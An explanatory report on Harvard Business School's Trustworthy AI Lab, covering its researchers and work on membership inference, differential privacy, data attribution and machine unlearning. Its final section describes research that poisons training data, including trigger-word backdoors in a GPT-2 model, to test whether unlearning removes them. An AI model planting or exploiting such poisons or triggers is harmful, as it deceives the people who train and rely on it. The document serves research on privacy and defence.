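# The Trustworthy AI Lab at Harvard Business School: Seth Neel's group and its research agenda

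## What is the Trustworthy AI Lab, and what does it set out to do?

The Trustworthy AI Lab is a research group at Harvard Business School that studies how to make machine-learning systems private, explainable, fair and safe. Assistant professors Seth Neel and Himabindu Lakkaraju have led its research. Neel works mainly on privacy and the data used to train models, and Lakkaraju works mainly on explaining models' decisions. Neel also runs the SAFR AI Lab, and Lakkaraju runs AI4LIFE. Both groups are part of the Trustworthy AI Lab, so its papers may come from either group or from both.

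The lab belongs to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, which was recently renamed from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, or D^3. In a press release, the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2024) said that it was founded in 2022 to use AI "to advance business and society". It also announced JPMorgan Chase and Boston Consulting Group as corporate partners and Microsoft as a research partner. The HBS AI Institute's *HBS AI Content & Learning* page lists Karim Lakhani, a professor at the business school, as faculty chair and Jen Stave as executive director. Other labs at the institute have worked on customer intelligence and on emotion in digital settings, subjects far removed from technical research on privacy. The institute has also funded part of the lab's research. Lakkaraju's curriculum vitae lists a D^3 grant of $600,000 for 2022 to 2025, as large as her biggest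 award from outside Harvard.

### The basic concepts, in a lending example

A bank's lending model illustrates most of the lab's subjects. Suppose the bank has records of 50,000 past loans, each showing the borrower's income, debts and years in their current job, and whether they repaid. A learning program uses these records, called the *training data*, to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) until the model's predictions fit the outcomes of those loans. The model then estimates each new applicant's chance of repaying, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 80%.

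*Membership inference* means working out whether a given record was in the training data. Models often fit their training records more closely than new ones, so someone who can query the bank's model may notice that its predictions for one person are unusually confident. That would reveal that the person once borrowed from the bank. If the bank had trained the model only on customers in arrears, it would also reveal that the person had fallen behind on payments.

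*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result of training. The bank achieves it by adding random noise as it trains. The definition compares two data sets, D and D′, that differ in a single borrower's record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

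With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including the borrower's record makes any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely, so an attacker has very little evidence of whether the record was included. A smaller ε generally requires more noise, which usually reduces accuracy.

*Data attribution* estimates how much particular training records affected a model's output. Suppose the model gave an applicant a score of 74%, and the bank suspects that 300 defaults in one town, all from the year a factory closed, lowered the score. The bank could retrain the model without those records and see how much the score changes. Retraining a large model for every such question takes too much computation, so attribution methods are designed to predict the result instead.

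*Machine unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen records, called the *forget set*, had never been in its training data. A former borrower might ask the bank to erase her data, but deleting her row from the database leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The bank could train a new model from scratch on the other 49,999 records. Researchers treat this *retrained model* as the standard, and unlearning methods are designed to approximate it with much less computing. People want unlearning for more than privacy. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, list copyright and safety among the motives and describe "fundamental mismatches" between the methods and what people want from them. Neel is one of the paper's more than thirty authors.

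*Algorithmic recourse* means telling someone who was rejected by a model what change in their data would reverse the decision. For example, a bank might tell a loan applicant that paying off $4,000 of debt would raise their score above the 80% needed for approval.

In this example, past borrowers may want their data protected or removed, because it has left traces in the model. Applicants are subject to the model's decisions and may want reasons for them. Neel's research has mostly concerned people in the borrowers' position, and Lakkaraju's mostly people in the applicants' position, although each has also done some work on the other group.

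The interests of borrowers and applicants can also conflict. In 2023 Lakkaraju, with Satyapriya Krishna and Jiaqi Ma, published a paper on the right to explanation and the right to be forgotten. If the bank updates its model because a borrower asks for their data to be deleted, the cut-off may shift, and the applicant who has paid off $4,000 to qualify may find that this is no longer enough.

### Two statements of purpose

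The SAFR AI Lab says it builds tools to make AI systems "more fair, transparent, privacy-preserving, and safe for users and society". Its members believe methods and experiments need to be grounded in theory, but that "theory alone is not the end goal", and they want to release tools that can affect practice in the near term. This mission statement covers Neel's own group rather than the whole Trustworthy AI Lab, and Lakkaraju sets out her aims separately.

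Privacy shows fairly clearly why a lab that wants to build usable tools also needs theory. If the bank tests its model against five known attacks and all five fail, it has learned only about those five. A proof of differential privacy also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided the bank's software does what the proof assumes. But useful proofs are much easier to get for simple models than for large neural networks, where researchers often have to rely on experiments. SAFR's recruiting reflected the need for both theory and experiments. An undated SAFR AI Lab advertisement offered one postdoctoral post on privacy, attribution and unlearning in systems such as language and vision models, and a "Theory Post Doc" on the fundamentals of differential privacy or fairness.

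On her homepage, Lakkaraju calls her field "trustworthy and regulatable AI". Her topics largely overlap with SAFR's, covering interpretability, fairness, privacy and robustness, but she adds the reasoning capabilities of models. Unlike SAFR, she also wants to understand and narrow the gaps between AI research and regulation, so her audience includes lawmakers and regulators as well as the engineers who might use a SAFR tool.

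One such gap appears in lending. A legislature can require lenders to explain why they refuse a loan, but someone then has to decide what counts as an explanation. Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, which Lakkaraju's group has studied as the "disagreement problem". A lender could comply with the letter of the rule by choosing whichever method gave the most convenient reason.

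In *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024), the group also turned a set of principles from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy into recommendations for practitioners, researchers and policy makers. Alex Oesterling and Usha Bhalla, the first two authors, are doctoral students whom Lakkaraju advises.

Lakkaraju also lists four questions behind her research. Three concern building models that are both accurate and interpretable, correcting bias in human and machine decisions, and protecting models and their explanations from attack. The fourth concerns missing evidence. For example, a bank knows whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. A model trained and tested only on accepted borrowers may therefore look better than it is. Lakkaraju was working on this "selective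 labels" problem by 2017, before she came to Harvard.

### Neel's path to Harvard

Neel's doctoral work already covered fairness and privacy, two of the four aims in the SAFR mission. According to Wikipedia's *Draft:Seth Neel*, he graduated from Harvard College in 2015, where he studied mathematics, and received his doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2020. His thesis, supervised by Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, presented new algorithms for fairness and privacy. A Wikipedia reviewer declined the draft for lacking reliable sources, so its details deserve some caution, but Neel's publication record fits it. The *Neel, Seth* page of ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists 15 papers by him between 2017 and 2025, six of them with Roth.

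Neel brought earlier work on differential privacy to the lab. In 2017, he, Roth and three co-authors developed a method that starts from the accuracy the user needs and looks for the strongest privacy compatible with it. The usual approach is to fix the privacy parameter ε and accept whatever accuracy results. A bank would probably find it more natural to start from accuracy.

In 2018 Kearns, Neel, Roth and Steven Wu published a paper on "fairness gerrymandering". A lending model may treat men and women alike on average, and each ethnic group alike on average, while still treating women of one ethnic group badly. The number of such combinations quickly grows too large to check by hand, so they developed algorithms for auditing a model across a very large collection of subgroups and for training one that passes the audit.

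Neel's work on unlearning also began with Roth. Two papers on it appeared in 2021, the year Neel joined the Harvard faculty. By then he had also co-founded Welligence Energy Analytics, which sells analysis of the energy industry. The *Seth Neel* entry in The Org, a directory of company staff, lists his first Harvard role as assistant professor and co-principal investigator of a "Secure and Fair Machine Learning Lab". The name resembles SAFR's, and the "co-" suggests that he shared the leadership of that lab from the start.

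### The researchers

Professors Neel and Lakkaraju share a lab but have written little together. The ML Anthology lists 71 publications by Lakkaraju, and only two of them are among Neel's 15: the 2023 paper on the privacy risks of recourse and a 2024 paper on unlearning in language models.

Martin Pawelczyk, the first author of both, has connected the two groups more than anyone else. Lakkaraju's curriculum vitae, whose latest entries date from 2025, lists him as a postdoctoral fellow under her supervision since 2023. He has also worked with Neel on two projects without Lakkaraju, one on whether unlearning can undo deliberate corruption of training data and one on proofs that a data attribution is correct.

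Ari Karchmer is the first author of the paper on attribution proofs, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Roy Rinberg worked with Neel, Kristian Georgiev, Aleksander Madry and others on a different project, an unlearning method that uses data attribution. According to his OpenDP profile, Rinberg is a Harvard doctoral student who works with Neel and the computer scientist Salil Vadhan, mainly on data privacy. Before Harvard, he was a software engineer at a company that makes laser sensors and wrote a master's thesis at Columbia.

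Two other researchers come from Lakkaraju's side of the lab. Shichang Zhang came to Harvard as a postdoctoral fellow in 2024, and the HBS AI Institute listed Zhang as part of the Trustworthy AI Lab in its summary of a paper on unifying several kinds of attribution. Zhang has since moved to Arizona State University, which lists Zhang as an assistant professor of information systems in its business school. Dan Ley, a doctoral student in computer science since 2022, works on recourse and on attribution for groups of training examples. The HBS AI Institute's *Dan Ley* page gives Ley's affiliation as the Trustworthy AI Lab.

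Students have done a fair amount of the research. As an undergraduate, Lillian Sun worked with Pawelczyk on whether a small model's trustworthy behaviour can carry over to a larger one. Catherine Huang and Christina Xiao, also undergraduates, worked with Lakkaraju on giving applicants recourse while leaking less about the training data. Huang went on to a trading firm and Xiao to Bloomberg. Jason Wang, Jeffrey Wang and Marvin Li worked with Neel as co-authors on a privacy attack against language models, and Peter Chang and Leor Fishman were his co-authors on a method for finding bias in data.

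### The lab in late 2026

Neel joined Google Research in 2025, and his half of the lab, the SAFR AI Lab, is taking no new students, according to a notice at the top of SAFR's homepage. SAFR's old advertisement is still online, but the student places in it are no longer open.

His standing at Harvard is less clear. Institute pages still list him as a principal investigator, and the Harvard Privacy Tools Project's *Seth Neel* page still lists him as an assistant professor, but university pages are often out of date. The Org lists him as both a Harvard professor and a senior research scientist at Google working on data efficiency and synthetic data. These listings are equally consistent with his being on leave and with his having left Harvard without anyone updating his old profiles.

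Lakkaraju's half of the lab has continued. The institute introduced her as principal investigator in the Trustworthy AI Lab when it covered a 2025 article in *Science* on evidence-based AI policy. Her group had a paper on interpretability at the ICLR conference in 2026. According to Zhang's homepage, which has news up to April 2026, Zhang is still a postdoctoral fellow working with Lakkaraju at the institute, and the ICML conference has accepted their joint paper on who deserves credit or blame for an AI system's behaviour.

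It is harder to judge whether the Trustworthy AI Lab will last as a unit of the institute. Its sister lab, the blackbox Lab, studied race, culture and digital markets and closed on July 1, 2025, at the end of a planned three-year cycle, according to its page on the HBS AI Institute's site. Lakkaraju's D^3 grant ran for about the same three years. If the institute gave all its first labs the same term, the Trustworthy AI Lab's would also have ended in 2025. A lab member's profile uses the institute's new name, but this is weak evidence that the lab continued past that date, because the institute has also added the name to older material, including its accounts of a December 2024 conference. The 2026 papers are better evidence, but they show an active research group, which could have published them without a lab of that name. Most likely, the work continues through Lakkaraju and her students,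 while Neel's group finishes its existing projects.

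## What can be learned about the data a model was trained on?

### Leaks through recourse

A bank's customers usually cannot see its lending model's parameters, or even its scores. But the bank may tell a refused applicant what to change, and this advice can reveal something about past borrowers. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) presents a membership inference attack that needs only a person's record and one piece of such advice.

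The attack relies on the model's *decision boundary*, which separates the records it would refuse from those it would approve. Training tends to push this boundary away from the training records, because the model becomes more confident about them, so other records are more likely to lie close to it. Many recourse methods look for the smallest change that moves a record across the boundary, so the size of the suggested change roughly measures the record's distance from it.

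Suppose someone wants to know whether Ana once borrowed from the bank. They know her income, debts and years in her job, and submit these as a new application. The bank refuses it and says that paying off $4,000 of debt would reverse the decision. If similar people who never borrowed from the bank would typically be told to pay off $2,500, the larger figure suggests that Ana's record was in the training data.

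The simplest version of the attack counts anyone above a fixed distance as a member of the training data. In a stronger version, the attacker trains substitute models on other people's records, gets each model's advice for Ana's record, and checks whether the bank's distance is unusual by comparison. Neither version requires the attacker to know whether Ana repaid a loan, unlike attacks based on the model's errors.

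Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel tested three recourse methods on census records, home-equity credit lines and the hospital records of diabetic patients. From each data set they took 10,000 records, using half to train the target model and leaving half for the attacker. One of their measures was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

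On the census and hospital data, the AUC stayed between about 0.50 and 0.51. The credit data leaked more. The simple attack reached 0.59 against a method that searches for the nearest change. The stronger attack reached 0.68 against a method that uses a generative model to keep its suggestions realistic. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this second attack would identify 5.1% of members.

However, the 0.68 came from reversing the rule and treating *short* distances as the sign of membership. The authors suggest that generative models tend to produce records close to their training data, which can outweigh the effect of the boundary. An attacker would have to know whether short or long distances indicate membership, perhaps by testing the attack on models of their own.

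"On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse" concludes that recourse causes "significant privacy leakage", but only one of its three real data sets shows this clearly. The risk may be greater for models that use more information about each person. On artificial data, the attack on linear models grew stronger as the number of features rose, up to 7,000, while the real data sets had at most 42.

Differential privacy would limit the leak. If the recourse method is (ε, 0)-differentially private, no attacker's average accuracy on members and non-members can exceed 1/2 + (1 − e^−ε)/2, which is about 54.8% when ε = 0.1. But the noise added for privacy may make the model less accurate, and it could move the boundary so that applicants have to make larger changes.

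### Detecting training text in language models

The obvious attack on a language model uses its *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts a text. A low loss suggests that the model has seen the text before, but a standard legal notice would probably have a low loss anyway. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MoPe*, instead added small random noise to the model's parameters and measured how much the loss rose. They expected a larger rise for training texts, because training had tuned the parameters to fit them.

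For a text x and a model with parameters θ, the statistic is

MoPe(x) = E[ℓ(x, θ + η) − ℓ(x, θ)],

where ℓ is the loss and η is random noise with variance σ² in each parameter. When the noise is small, this is approximately σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian matrix, which measures how sharply the loss curves around the current parameters. The attacker needs access to the parameters, so the method works on models that people can download but not through an ordinary chat service.

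Li and colleagues tested MoPe on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For each model, they compared 1,000 training texts with 1,000 held-out texts. MoPe clearly beat the loss attack on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Its best AUC was 0.65, against 0.51 for the loss attack. The advantage disappeared on the two largest models, and Li and colleagues suspected their estimate of the curvature became noisier as models grew.

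Three years later, the same four people found a more basic problem with such tests. In *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they point out that Pythia's developers had removed duplicates from the training texts but not from the held-out ones, so the two sets differed for reasons unrelated to what the model had seen. On some published versions of this data, a classifier that only counts words can reach an AUC of 0.86 without using the language model.

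For a fairer test, the researchers took each model at training step 97,000 and compared texts it had already seen with texts due to come later in the same random order. Word-counting and similar classifiers could not distinguish the two groups, and neither could MoPe.

| Model size (parameters) | Loss attack AUC, 2023 | MoPe AUC, 2023 | MoPe AUC, fairer test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.507 | 0.612 | 0.487 |
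| 160 million | 0.512 | 0.646 | 0.495 |
| 410 million | 0.513 | 0.650 | 0.504 |
| 1 billion | 0.516 | 0.567 | 0.495 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.504 | 0.565 | 0.493 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.523 | 0.522 | not tested |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.516 | not tested |

The retest averaged over 10 noisy copies of each model, while the original used 20 for models of these sizes. The smaller number of copies probably cannot explain a fall from 0.65 to 0.50. Most of MoPe's apparent success probably came from differences between the two sets of texts.

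The same problem casts doubt on some of the group's later work. *Pandora's White-Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier on measurements of the model's gradients for 10,000 known members and 10,000 non-members. On a Pythia model with a billion parameters, it identified 22% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. But the training and held-out texts came from the Pile's original split, so the classifier may have learned to tell those two sets of texts apart rather than to detect the effects of training. The 2026 paper did not retest the classifier.

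Their results on *fine-tuning*, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own data, are more convincing. Their attack compared a text's loss before and after fine-tuning, which largely cancels out how predictable the text already was, and it was nearly perfect. They could also recover more than half of the fine-tuning data after three passes of training. A bank that fine-tunes an open model on customers' letters takes a much larger privacy risk than the weak results on pre-training suggest.

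Attacks on pre-trained models might fail because training on one text leaves almost no trace, or because the attacks are too weak to find it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested a much stronger attack, which involved training over 4,000 reference models on different subsets of the data. The attack beat chance against models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters trained once on a realistic amount of text, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Repetition made detection easier. When they trained a small model twice on half the data, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

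Attacks that don't use reference models also remain limited. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the best average AUC was 0.68. Two attacks reached that score, including one of the simplest, which compares a text's loss with how well ordinary software can compress it. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other material, so an average over many kinds of text can hide large differences.

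The clearest evidence comes from a controlled experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The developers' original model had gone through the same stage without these documents, which made it a nearly ideal comparison.

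Even with this comparison, an attacker could rarely identify a document that the model had been trained on once. The AUC was 0.77, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the attack caught only 3.8% of the training documents. If 100 of 10,000 suspected documents had been in the training data, the attack would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag 99.

Collections were much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. Repetition also made detection easier. The attack caught most individual research papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times.

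A publisher with a large archive may therefore be able to show that a developer trained a model on it, while someone who wrote a single article probably cannot. The publisher would still need similar documents that were not in the training data, and a closely related model for comparison. Outsiders have no such comparison model for leading commercial models, because the developers keep their data and training methods private. A test that fails to detect a text is therefore weak evidence that the text was not in the training data.

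### Measuring what the training data did

Data attribution usually starts with someone who already has the training data and wants to know how it affected the model. A datamodel answers this with a simple formula. For N training examples, it predicts the output of a model trained on a subset S as

g(S) = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_N s_N,

where sᵢ is 1 if S includes example i and 0 if not. Each weight wᵢ is the estimated effect of including that example.

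In the lending example, suppose each of the 300 suspect defaults has a weight of −0.02 percentage points. Together they lowered the score by 6 points, so the datamodel predicts that a lending model trained without them would give the applicant a score of 80% instead of 74%, just enough for approval.

To estimate the weights, the bank trains a new model on a random subset of its records, notes the applicant's score, and repeats this with many other subsets. It then finds the weights that best predict the scores. Each score requires a full training run, and with 50,000 records the bank must estimate 50,000 weights. Most weights are tiny compared with the variation in scores from all the other records and from randomness in training, so the bank needs many runs. Methods that set most weights to zero reduce the number of runs needed, and the bank can reuse the same retrained models for other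 applicants.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) showed in *Datamodels* that such a simple formula can work for neural networks. They predicted the outputs of networks trained on new random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and the predictions matched the real outputs almost perfectly. These subsets were drawn in the same random way as those used to fit the weights. The weights may not be as accurate for the bank's question, which removes one related group and keeps everything else.

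The method also requires a great deal of computation. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) reports that Ilyas and colleagues trained three million networks for this work. Even the datamodel-based unlearning method that Neel helped develop required more than 10,000 trained models. Other methods need less computation because they use gradients to approximate the effect of retraining, but they often rely on assumptions that do not hold for neural networks.

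### Checking someone else's attribution

If only large companies can afford attribution, others have to trust their results. Suppose the bank buys loan records from several lenders and pays each according to how much its records affect the model. The bank could halve all the weights and pay half as much. Karchmer and colleagues designed a protocol that lets a lender (the *verifier*) check the weights with far less computing than the bank (the *prover*) uses.

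The lender could train models on a few random subsets and measure how well the bank's weights predict their outputs. But suppose the average squared error is 0.22. The lender cannot tell whether this is the best that any weights could achieve or whether honest weights would give 0.022. The protocol therefore checks that the error is within a chosen margin ε of the best possible. (This ε measures prediction error and has nothing to do with the ε of differential privacy.)

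The lender can estimate the lowest possible error without finding the best weights. The method, published by Saunshi and colleagues in 2022, compares the outputs of models trained on related pairs of subsets. How quickly the outputs diverge as the subsets become less alike shows how much of the variation comes from examples acting separately. The rest comes from examples acting in combination, and it is the lowest possible error because no simple sum of weights can capture it.

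Done alone, this would take the lender a number of training runs proportional to 1/ε³. The protocol moves most of them to the bank:

1. The lender sends the bank a list of random subsets, with a random seed for each so that both sides can reproduce the training. It secretly picks some of them for checking.
2. The bank trains a model on every subset and returns the models along with its attribution weights.
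3. The lender repeats the training for the subsets it picked and stops if any of the models do not match.
4. The lender uses the bank's models to estimate the best possible error, and trains some new models of its own to measure the error of the bank's weights. It accepts the weights if the two errors are close enough.

The lender will probably catch at least one fake if the bank fakes many models, and a few fakes barely change the estimate. Karchmer and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the lender accepts good weights from an honest bank. With the same probability, it does not accept weights outside the margin, even if the bank cheats with unlimited computing power. The number of training runs the lender needs grows in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε², regardless of how many records the bank has. For ε = 0.05, 1/ε² is 400 and 1/ε³ is 8,000, although the actual numbers of runs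 would also depend on constants the theorem doesn't specify.

The paper contains no experiments, and some of its assumptions would be hard to meet in practice. Both sides need the full training set, so each lender would see its competitors' customer records. The theorem also assumes the same seed always produces the same model, but graphics processors can introduce small differences. A check that tolerates these differences may give a dishonest bank some room to cheat. The lender must also be able to train the model itself hundreds of times or more, which might be possible for a lending model but not for a large language model.

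A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers the weights as a whole. Karchmer and colleagues code an excluded example as −1 rather than 0. With this coding and a 50% chance of including each example, the extra error from false weights is the sum of the squared differences between them and the best weights. Halving every weight can add a lot of error, so the lender would often catch it, but changing one weight adds very little.

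For example, suppose the model's output lies between −1 and 1 and there are 50,000 records. The squares of the best weights sum to at most 1, so the average squared weight is at most 0.00002. If the bank sets a typical record's weight to zero, the error rises by no more than about that amount. To detect this increase, the lender would need an ε below 0.00002, so 1/ε² would exceed 2.5 billion, far more than the three million networks used to build the original datamodels. The protocol therefore couldn't protect a person who supplied a single record, though it could protect a lender that supplied thousands.

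The lender also learns only that the weights are close to the best linear ones, which may still predict poorly if combinations of records matter a lot.

### Three kinds of attribution

The protocol also works for attribution to a model's internal parts, with a list of components in place of the list of training examples. This supports a broader argument by Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, that researchers should treat attribution to input features, training data and model components as versions of one problem.

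In the lending example, the bank could ask how an applicant's score depends on their debts, on the 300 defaults, or on one neuron inside the model. In each case it can remove the item and see how the score changes, use gradients to estimate the change, or fit a linear formula to the results of many removals. LIME, a popular explanation method, fits such a formula to input features, much as datamodels do for training examples.

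This comparison helps researchers find methods they could transfer between areas. For instance, some methods for features and training data use second derivatives, and Zhang and colleagues suggest trying these on components. They also identify problems common to all three areas, including heavy computation, results that vary between runs, and disagreement about how to judge whether an attribution is correct.

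So far the unification is mostly a classification of existing methods. Earlier work had shown mathematically that eight feature-attribution methods approximate the model near a particular input, differing in how they define "near" and measure error. Zhang and colleagues only hypothesise that something similar holds for data and component attribution. They also accept that their categories leave out some methods and that each field may benefit from continuing to develop separately.

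The three kinds of attribution also differ greatly in how much computation they need. Testing the effect of an applicant's debts takes one more run of the existing model, whereas testing the effect of the 300 defaults requires training a new one. The answers are also useful for different things. An applicant can pay off debts but cannot change the bank's old loan records, while a bank that finds errors in those records needs to know which ones affected its decisions. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to combine the three kinds of attribution and what to conclude when they conflict.

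## Can a trained model be made to forget particular data?

### What counts as forgetting

Unlearning is meant to produce a model that matches one retrained without the forget set. Because training involves chance, two runs on the same records usually end with different parameters. Researchers therefore compare how likely unlearning and retraining are to produce any given model, rather than requiring the same parameters.

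Let A be the training method, D the full data and F the forget set. An unlearning method U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every forget set F and every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. When ε and δ are small, someone who examines the final model has very little evidence of whether the bank unlearned a record or never used it.

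The unlearning inequality has the same form as the one that defines differential privacy, but it compares deletion with retraining rather than training with and without a record. A bank that had trained its model with differential privacy could leave the model unchanged after one deletion request and still satisfy the unlearning inequality with the same ε. But ε grows in proportion to the number of records deleted, and the noise that differential privacy adds lowers accuracy even if nobody asks for a deletion.

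### A proof for simple models

In *Descent-to-Delete* (2020), Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi proved that a fairly simple two-step method meets this definition when the loss is *strongly convex*. Plotted against the parameters, such a loss forms a single bowl that curves upwards in every direction. Many standard credit-scoring models have a strongly convex loss.

Deleting one of n records moves the loss-minimizing parameters by at most 2L/(mn), where L limits how steep any one record's loss can be and m is the smallest curvature. The bank starts from its old parameters and takes a few steps of gradient descent on the remaining records. Each step multiplies the distance to the new minimum by at most (M − m)/(M + m), where M is the largest curvature. The bank then adds random noise to every parameter before it publishes the model. A retrained model would also end up very close to the new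 minimum, so a little noise makes the two models hard to tell apart.

Suppose L = 1, m = 0.1 and M = 0.3. Deleting one of the 50,000 records moves the minimum of the loss by at most 0.0004, and each gradient step halves the model's distance to the new minimum. After ten steps, adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.00008 gives ε = 0.1 with δ at one in a million. Without the gradient steps, the bank would need about 250 times as much noise.

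The saving in computation is modest here. If the parameters could lie anywhere in a region 10 units across, training from scratch takes about 25 steps under the theorem, and a deletion takes ten. The main advance was that the method could handle any number of deletions. Earlier methods became slower or less accurate as requests accumulated, but Neel and colleagues showed that ten steps per deletion keep the error bounded.

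The basic version starts each deletion from a noise-free copy of the parameters, which the bank must keep secret. The guarantee covers only the published model, so it would not hold against someone who stole that copy. In a variant, the bank keeps only the noisy parameters but takes somewhat more steps.

The proof does not carry over to deep networks because their loss has many low points rather than one. Removing a record could lead training to a different low point, and nothing limits how far away it is. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) also explain in *Attribute-to-Delete* that, in practice, once a network has fitted a record, further training on the other records hardly changes its predictions for that one. Methods with proofs for deep networks exist, but they tend to reduce accuracy or require the developer to change how the network is initially trained.

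### Unlearning through the prompt

Some companies can use a model only through another company's service, so they cannot change its parameters. *In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposed changing the prompt instead.

Suppose the bank has fine-tuned a language model to label loan applications "good" or "poor", and the training data included Ana's record with the label "good". To unlearn her record, the bank begins every prompt with it and the label "poor". The bank then adds two to six other training records with their correct labels, followed by the new application. The wrong label lowers the model's confidence about Ana, ideally to the level of a model trained without her record. The correct examples keep the wrong label from having too large an effect. With only two correct examples, the prompt lowered the confidence too far, and Ana's record would have been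 easier to detect than before.

To test the method, Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on different random samples, so that only some had trained on the forget set. They applied the prompt to those models, then ran a membership inference attack that tried to distinguish them from the others. If unlearning were perfect, an attack with a 1% false-alarm rate would also have a 1% detection rate.

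The main comparison was with *gradient ascent*, which adjusts the parameters to increase the loss on the forget set. On a Bloom language model with 1.1 billion parameters, the detection rate was lower with the prompt than with gradient ascent in 14 of 16 comparisons, which covered 1 to 20 deletions. Gradient ascent preserved more accuracy than the prompt when there were few deletions, but its accuracy fell sharply at 20.

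The results on a question-answering data set show how much the prompt can cost:

| Deletions | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.41% | 1.83% | 72.0% | 68.7% |
| 10 | 2.47% | 1.40% | 72.2% | 60.3% |

The attack was weak even before unlearning, so there was little leakage to remove. At ten deletions, the bank would lose 12 points of accuracy by removing it. The prompt's effect was specific, though, since it worked less well when the researchers left the label correct or relabelled an unrelated record instead.

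The method leaves the parameters unchanged, so anyone who obtains the model without the prompt has a model trained on Ana's record. It therefore fails the formal definition whenever people can inspect the parameters. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) also objects that producing incorrect outputs "does not constitute true forgetting". This objection is less convincing, because the wrong label is meant to reproduce the confidence of a model that never had the record, and the tests suggest that it partly does.

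More seriously, the bank has to keep Ana's record to put it in every prompt, which is close to the opposite of what she asked for. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can sometimes reconstruct a prompt from a model's outputs. They present the method as a way to "patch" a model until its next retraining, which seems reasonable provided the bank controls all access to the model and Ana agrees to the delay.

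### Testing unlearning with poisoned data

Membership attacks may be too weak to find what an unlearning method leaves behind. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) looked for effects that are easier to measure. They corrupted a small part of the training data, trained a model on the full dataset, and gave each unlearning method every corrupted example to remove. A successful method should produce a model that behaves as if it had been trained only on the clean data.

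They tested eight methods on an image classifier (ResNet-18, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10) and a language model (GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on film reviews). Some of the poisons lowered overall accuracy, some caused errors on particular images, and others caused errors whenever a trigger word appeared. Each method could use up to 10% of the original training computation. The researchers considered this generous, since 10% of the cost of training a large model is still a lot of money.

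The following results are for the general poison, with 1,250 corrupted images:

| Treatment | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| No unlearning | 69.6% |
| Further training on the clean images | 86.7% |
| SCRUB (fine-tuning to agree with the old model on clean images and disagree on the forget set) | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
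| Gradient ascent | 10.0% |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2% |

Further training on clean images recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it usually failed against the targeted poisons, even when overall accuracy looked good. Three of the other methods made the model worse. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of targeted poisons on the image classifier but gave no similar improvement on GPT-2. No method matched retraining across all the tests.

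The fourth poison was random noise, which does almost no harm and serves purely as a test of forgetting. The researchers added faint noise ξ to each chosen training example and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they calculated the gradient g, which measures how the model's loss on the original, clean example responds to small changes in the input, and computed

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (σ‖g‖),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise had no effect on the model, I follows a standard normal distribution with an average of zero. A consistently positive average means that the noise still influences the model.

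This works well because the noise is independent of everything else in the data. A low loss on Ana's record may only mean that she resembles other borrowers, but no other record could make the model's gradient align with the random noise drawn for hers. Fresh noise from the same distribution also provides a fair comparison group, which many membership tests on language models have lacked. The test needs only one training run, while the strongest membership attacks on unlearning need hundreds.

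Most of the eight methods looked successful under a standard membership attack, but the noise test showed that none removed every trace. Someone has to add the noise before training, so the bank could use this test to choose an unlearning method but not to check whether it had erased an ordinary borrower's record.

Pawelczyk and colleagues proposed two explanations for the failures and tested both on simple linear models. Poisoned examples move the parameters further than ordinary ones, so a small amount of computation may not be enough to move them back. Poisoned examples also move the parameters nearly at right angles to the directions in which clean data pushes them, so training on clean data alone does little to reverse the shift, no matter how long it runs.

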